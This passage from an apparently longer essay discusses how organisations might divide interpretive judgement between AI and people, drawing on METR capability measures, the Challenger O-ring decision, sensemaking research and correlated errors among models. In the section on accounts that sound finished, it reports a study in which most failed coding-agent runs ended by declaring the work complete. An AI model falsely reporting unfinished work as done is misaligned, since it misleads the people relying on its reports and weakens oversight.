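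More recent evidence comes from METR, which tests AI models. Its best-known measure rates models by how long people take to do the tasks that the models can complete. On the original measure, that time was doubling every four months for leading models, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure, and METR has now added tasks that call for judgement. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the new AI tests that models designed useful.

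Yet models are also improving at open-ended work. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year ago were clearly below it, though a design can presumably meet a minimum standard without being worth using. It is hard to say whether the gap is growing, because METR measures one side in hours and the other by its staff's opinion.

The laboratories still divide the work in a similar way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. This division may reflect caution as well as the agents' limits. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, but says it would still work under human supervision.

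### Challenger and the human baseline

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied people who failed to change their frame in a case where no algorithm was making the decisions.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster, and the engineers feared that a freezing night would make the rubber too stiff to seal. NASA managers questioned the evidence, which included O-ring damage on a launch at 75°F as well as on the coldest launch so far, at 53°F. Thiokol's managers talked it over among themselves and withdrew the advice. A joint leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

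Vaughan found that managers had largely followed the safety rules, contrary to a common explanation that they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. Under the original design, hot gas was never supposed to damage the O-rings. When engineers found erosion after a flight in 1981, they investigated it, calculated that the seal had a margin of safety and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. The shuttle kept returning safely, so when they found worse damage they widened the range of damage they accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The warnings arrived one at a time, often with undamaged flights in between, and came to seem routine, although they look obvious in hindsight.

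AI could have helped with part of this. The people arguing that evening had looked mainly at the flights with damage. A presidential commission later compared all the flights and found O-ring damage on all four with joints at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. A present-day model could make that comparison in seconds if asked. But if a manager had used it to summarise NASA's records, the result might have been an accurate account of engineers reviewing the erosion many times and accepting it.

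The Challenger disaster supports Przegalinska's reply that critics compare real algorithms with ideal people. However, the second reading also came from people. Thiokol's engineers presented it the night before the launch, just as government lawyers had identified Robodebt's flaw before that scheme began. Both organisations lacked someone with authority who would act on an unwelcome reading, and they might also have ignored the same reading from a machine.

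### Handing the interpretation to AI

People can check very little of what an automated organisation does. The insurer's auditor reads 50 of its 5,000 claims a week, and a language model could read them all. In *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, Hill (2026) hypothesises that firms would check far more if such checking became very cheap. (Jev is a model that TypeSafe AI sells for quick, structured decisions.) A firm that now examines a tenth of its transactions could examine them all, or assess a proposal against twenty criteria instead of three. This remains a hypothesis because the cost of preparing evidence and handling exceptions may not fall with the price of the model.

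Supporters of handing interpretation to AI can also cite the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which adding people to an AI that outperformed them made the results worse. If AI becomes better than people at interpreting unusual claims, the firm's insistence on a human reading will harm customers. The knowledge that claims specialists are losing would then matter little, as the ability to calculate premiums by hand does now.

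If AI could do the sensemaking itself, that would be the most complete answer to the erosion argument. But an ambiguous file, unlike a premium, has no agreed answer to check against, so the insurer might learn that its AI had misread a street only from what happened afterwards. Hill cites Addis and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT's repeated ratings of creative work were about as consistent as those of human experts. That is encouraging for work with no agreed answer, but consistent ratings can still be wrong.

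Hill also separates three activities that people tend to lump together as judgement. Evaluation means assessing something against a criterion. Organisational judgement means deciding which considerations matter and what to conclude from them, and authorisation means deciding whether those conclusions are good enough to commit the organisation to action. A model can correctly find that forty claims meet the insurer's criteria for fraud without showing that the criteria make sense.

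A language model can also criticise the criteria if someone asks it to, so the distinction doesn't mark a permanent limit on machines. But it does show that an insurer buying cheap evaluation would get more scores and still have to decide whether to accept a criticism that would cost it money.

### Preparing the evidence, leaving the conclusion to people

*How Much Can AI Understand?* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2026) proposes a division of labour for groups that need to understand a long, tangled discussion. The AI selects and arranges the material (interpretive work), and people work out what it means (interpretation). The model uses five stages from earlier research on intelligence analysts, and the table applies these stages to the flooded street.

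| Stage | In the claims office | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Search and filter | Find the files and calls from one street | A person, with AI support |
| Read and extract | Pull out dates and what each caller saw | A person, with AI support |
| Organise | Arrange the floods by time and house number | A person, with AI support |
| Build a case | Conclude that a main burst | A person |
| Tell the story | Explain this to the manager who can suspend refusals | A person |

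Cho and colleagues based the model on two studies of experienced Wikipedia editors. The editors considered the arguments in a discussion, but also who was making them and the community's unwritten conventions. A summary that left these out could mislead a newcomer. In the claims office, a note that "staff suspect fraud" means less to someone who knows the team leader spent ten years as a fraud investigator.

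The boundary between the two kinds of work is less firm than it looks in the table. An AI that leaves the wet road out of its summary has nearly settled the conclusion before anyone starts building a case. Cho and colleagues recognise that the more the system selects, the less people have to read and the more they have to trust its selection. They warn that the system could drop minority opinions and make a group seem to agree more than it does. As safeguards, they propose linking every summary to the original text and giving reasons for what the system selected. They argue that these risks exist and that the safeguards would help, but they measured neither.

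*Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work* (Guan and Rieh, 2026) concentrates on keeping disagreement visible. In its proposed design, each person has a partner agent that looks for gaps in their reasoning. In the paper's example, a financial analyst thinks that widening credit spreads predict falling shares, and her agent asks about the times when spreads widened and shares didn't fall. A similar question about the undamaged flights would have helped Thiokol's engineers. When the analyst submits her idea to the group, a second agent works out how it relates to the others' findings, and a third records who contributed what, and on what evidence.

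If a colleague submits a rival explanation, the shared space keeps both explanations as separate candidates until people choose between them. The former fraud investigator and her colleague from the phone lines could then attach evidence to "fraud ring" and "burst main", and a manager could see that the question was still open. Guan and Rieh illustrate the design with an invented scenario and haven't tested it. A group could keep both candidates forever, which wouldn't help the man whose kitchen was ruined.

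*Sensemaking AI* (Comes, 2026) applies the idea to whole networks of people and machines, especially in crises that leave little time to think. The proposal has three parts. Automation should leave room for reinterpretation, for example by slowing down when necessary, showing where its information came from, inviting dissent and handing decisions back to people. Control should cover the network as well as each user, with circuit breakers that stop one automated decision from setting off others. Systems should also display the value assumptions built into them so that people can revise them. At the insurer, that would mean showing staff the £1,000 figure that someone chose for the harm of refusing an honest customer.

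Comes reviewed 101 papers on human-centred AI, which aims to keep people in control, and found that only 22 considered AI working with several people at once. Two-thirds looked at AI helping a single decision-maker. One person sorted all the papers, and the search ended in February 2025, so the proportions are uncertain and newer work is missing. Still, the review suggests that researchers had mostly studied individuals using AI and knew much less about the conversation between colleagues that Weick thought essential.

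### Keeping it with people who answer for the result

A third view is that accepting a reading commits people to act on it, and no machine can take over that commitment. If the office settles on "burst main", someone has to telephone forty families, tell the director that November's savings were false and challenge the water company. People who expect to do these things have a reason to ask whether the reading is right. They can explain it later, and colleagues who helped to reach it are more likely to stand by it. Cho and colleagues give a related warning that a group may act on a consensus that exists only in the AI's summary, and that the disagreement may return later as conflict.

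Comes adds that people work out what they value while they interpret a situation together, which is close to Dewey's account of judgement. A handler who is given a finished interpretation, even a correct one, misses the chance to change the question. Comes also warns that people who hand morally difficult decisions to machines may become less able to make them. This warning is a prediction, and the trials of skill loss with chatbots and tutors didn't test moral judgement.

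Responsibility doesn't guarantee a good reading, though. The managers at NASA and Thiokol were answerable for the launch and still misread the risk, and they weren't on the shuttle. At the insurer, the bus driver and his neighbours live with the consequences of the handler's reading, and she doesn't. If interpretation belongs to those who bear the result, the firm should let claimants see and correct the account of their case before it decides. That is a good idea, but it does little to protect the handler's job.

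The argument is more convincing if it requires only that a person authorise the reading, know what it is based on and be able to stop it. Hill points out that formal accountability gives little assurance when the accountable person has neither that knowledge nor that power. An AI may still propose the reading, and the firm can bear the cost of a mistake whoever made it, as Nolla Health must under its agreement with Utah.

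### Accounts that sound finished

Language models easily produce plausible explanations, and a manager who reads three clear paragraphs about a fraud ring may never consider other explanations.

Researchers have measured one half of this risk, that agents themselves stop too early. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of ten models in one coding tool, Claude Code, in which 641 of the 849 failed runs (75.5%) ended with a message that the work was complete. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested finished with hours left and less than half their credit spent, although their papers fell short of the standard they had set themselves.

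A fluent AI account may also make people stop asking questions. Guan and Rieh argue that people given a ready-made summary only judge whether it sounds plausible, instead of sorting the evidence themselves. Experiments on automation bias make this likely, but they used tasks with right answers. A direct test would give two groups of handlers the same ambiguous file, give only one group an AI's account of it, and count how many further questions each group asked. An account that listed three possible readings might instead prompt people to ask more.

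### One reading for everyone

Suppose ten insurers cover homes along another burst main, and each has a separate claims team with a 30% chance of recognising the cause. If the teams work independently, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97%.

Now suppose all ten insurers buy the same model, which has a 60% chance of reading the flood correctly. The average number of insurers that read it correctly rises from three to six, but because the model gives them all the same answer, there is a 40% chance that none does. Customers are better served on average, but the industry is less likely to discover when it is wrong. Real firms would give the model different files and instructions, so their readings wouldn't match exactly.

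Some indirect evidence suggests that AI interpretations vary less than people's. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites work in which research agents explored a narrower range of questions than people do. That work is about research, though, and none of these studies measured how far firms in one industry converge on the same interpretation.

A single insurer might try to protect itself by asking several models. Hill reports that Kohli (2026) tested this with nine leading models from seven families, which had to judge whether one statement follows from another. The models tended to make the same mistakes, so their nine votes held about as much information as two independent votes.

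Adding models helps surprisingly little. If the errors of each pair have the same correlation, ρ, a standard approximation is that n judges are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nine judges are worth two when ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, a hundred judges are worth only about 2.3.

Suppose a fraud ring and a burst main are equally likely at first, each of nine models picks the right explanation 70% of the time, and all nine choose fraud. If the models were independent, the odds of fraud would be (0.7 / 0.3)⁹, or about 2,050 to 1. If their nine votes were worth only two independent ones, the odds would be 5.4 to 1, and a manager who counted all nine would be almost certain of fraud despite a 16% chance that the main had burst.

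Kohli's problems have agreed answers, so the correlation could be higher or lower for an ambiguous file. The danger also depends on whether managers mistake agreement between models for independent evidence, which Hill leaves to future research. People's votes can be correlated too. Many engineers and managers approved the shuttle's O-rings over the years, but each review started from the last one's conclusion that the damage was acceptable.

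Hill advises looking for different evidence, different methods or human expertise instead of consulting more models of the same kind. At the insurer, all nine models have read the same forty objections. The water company's record of when the pressure dropped would be different evidence.
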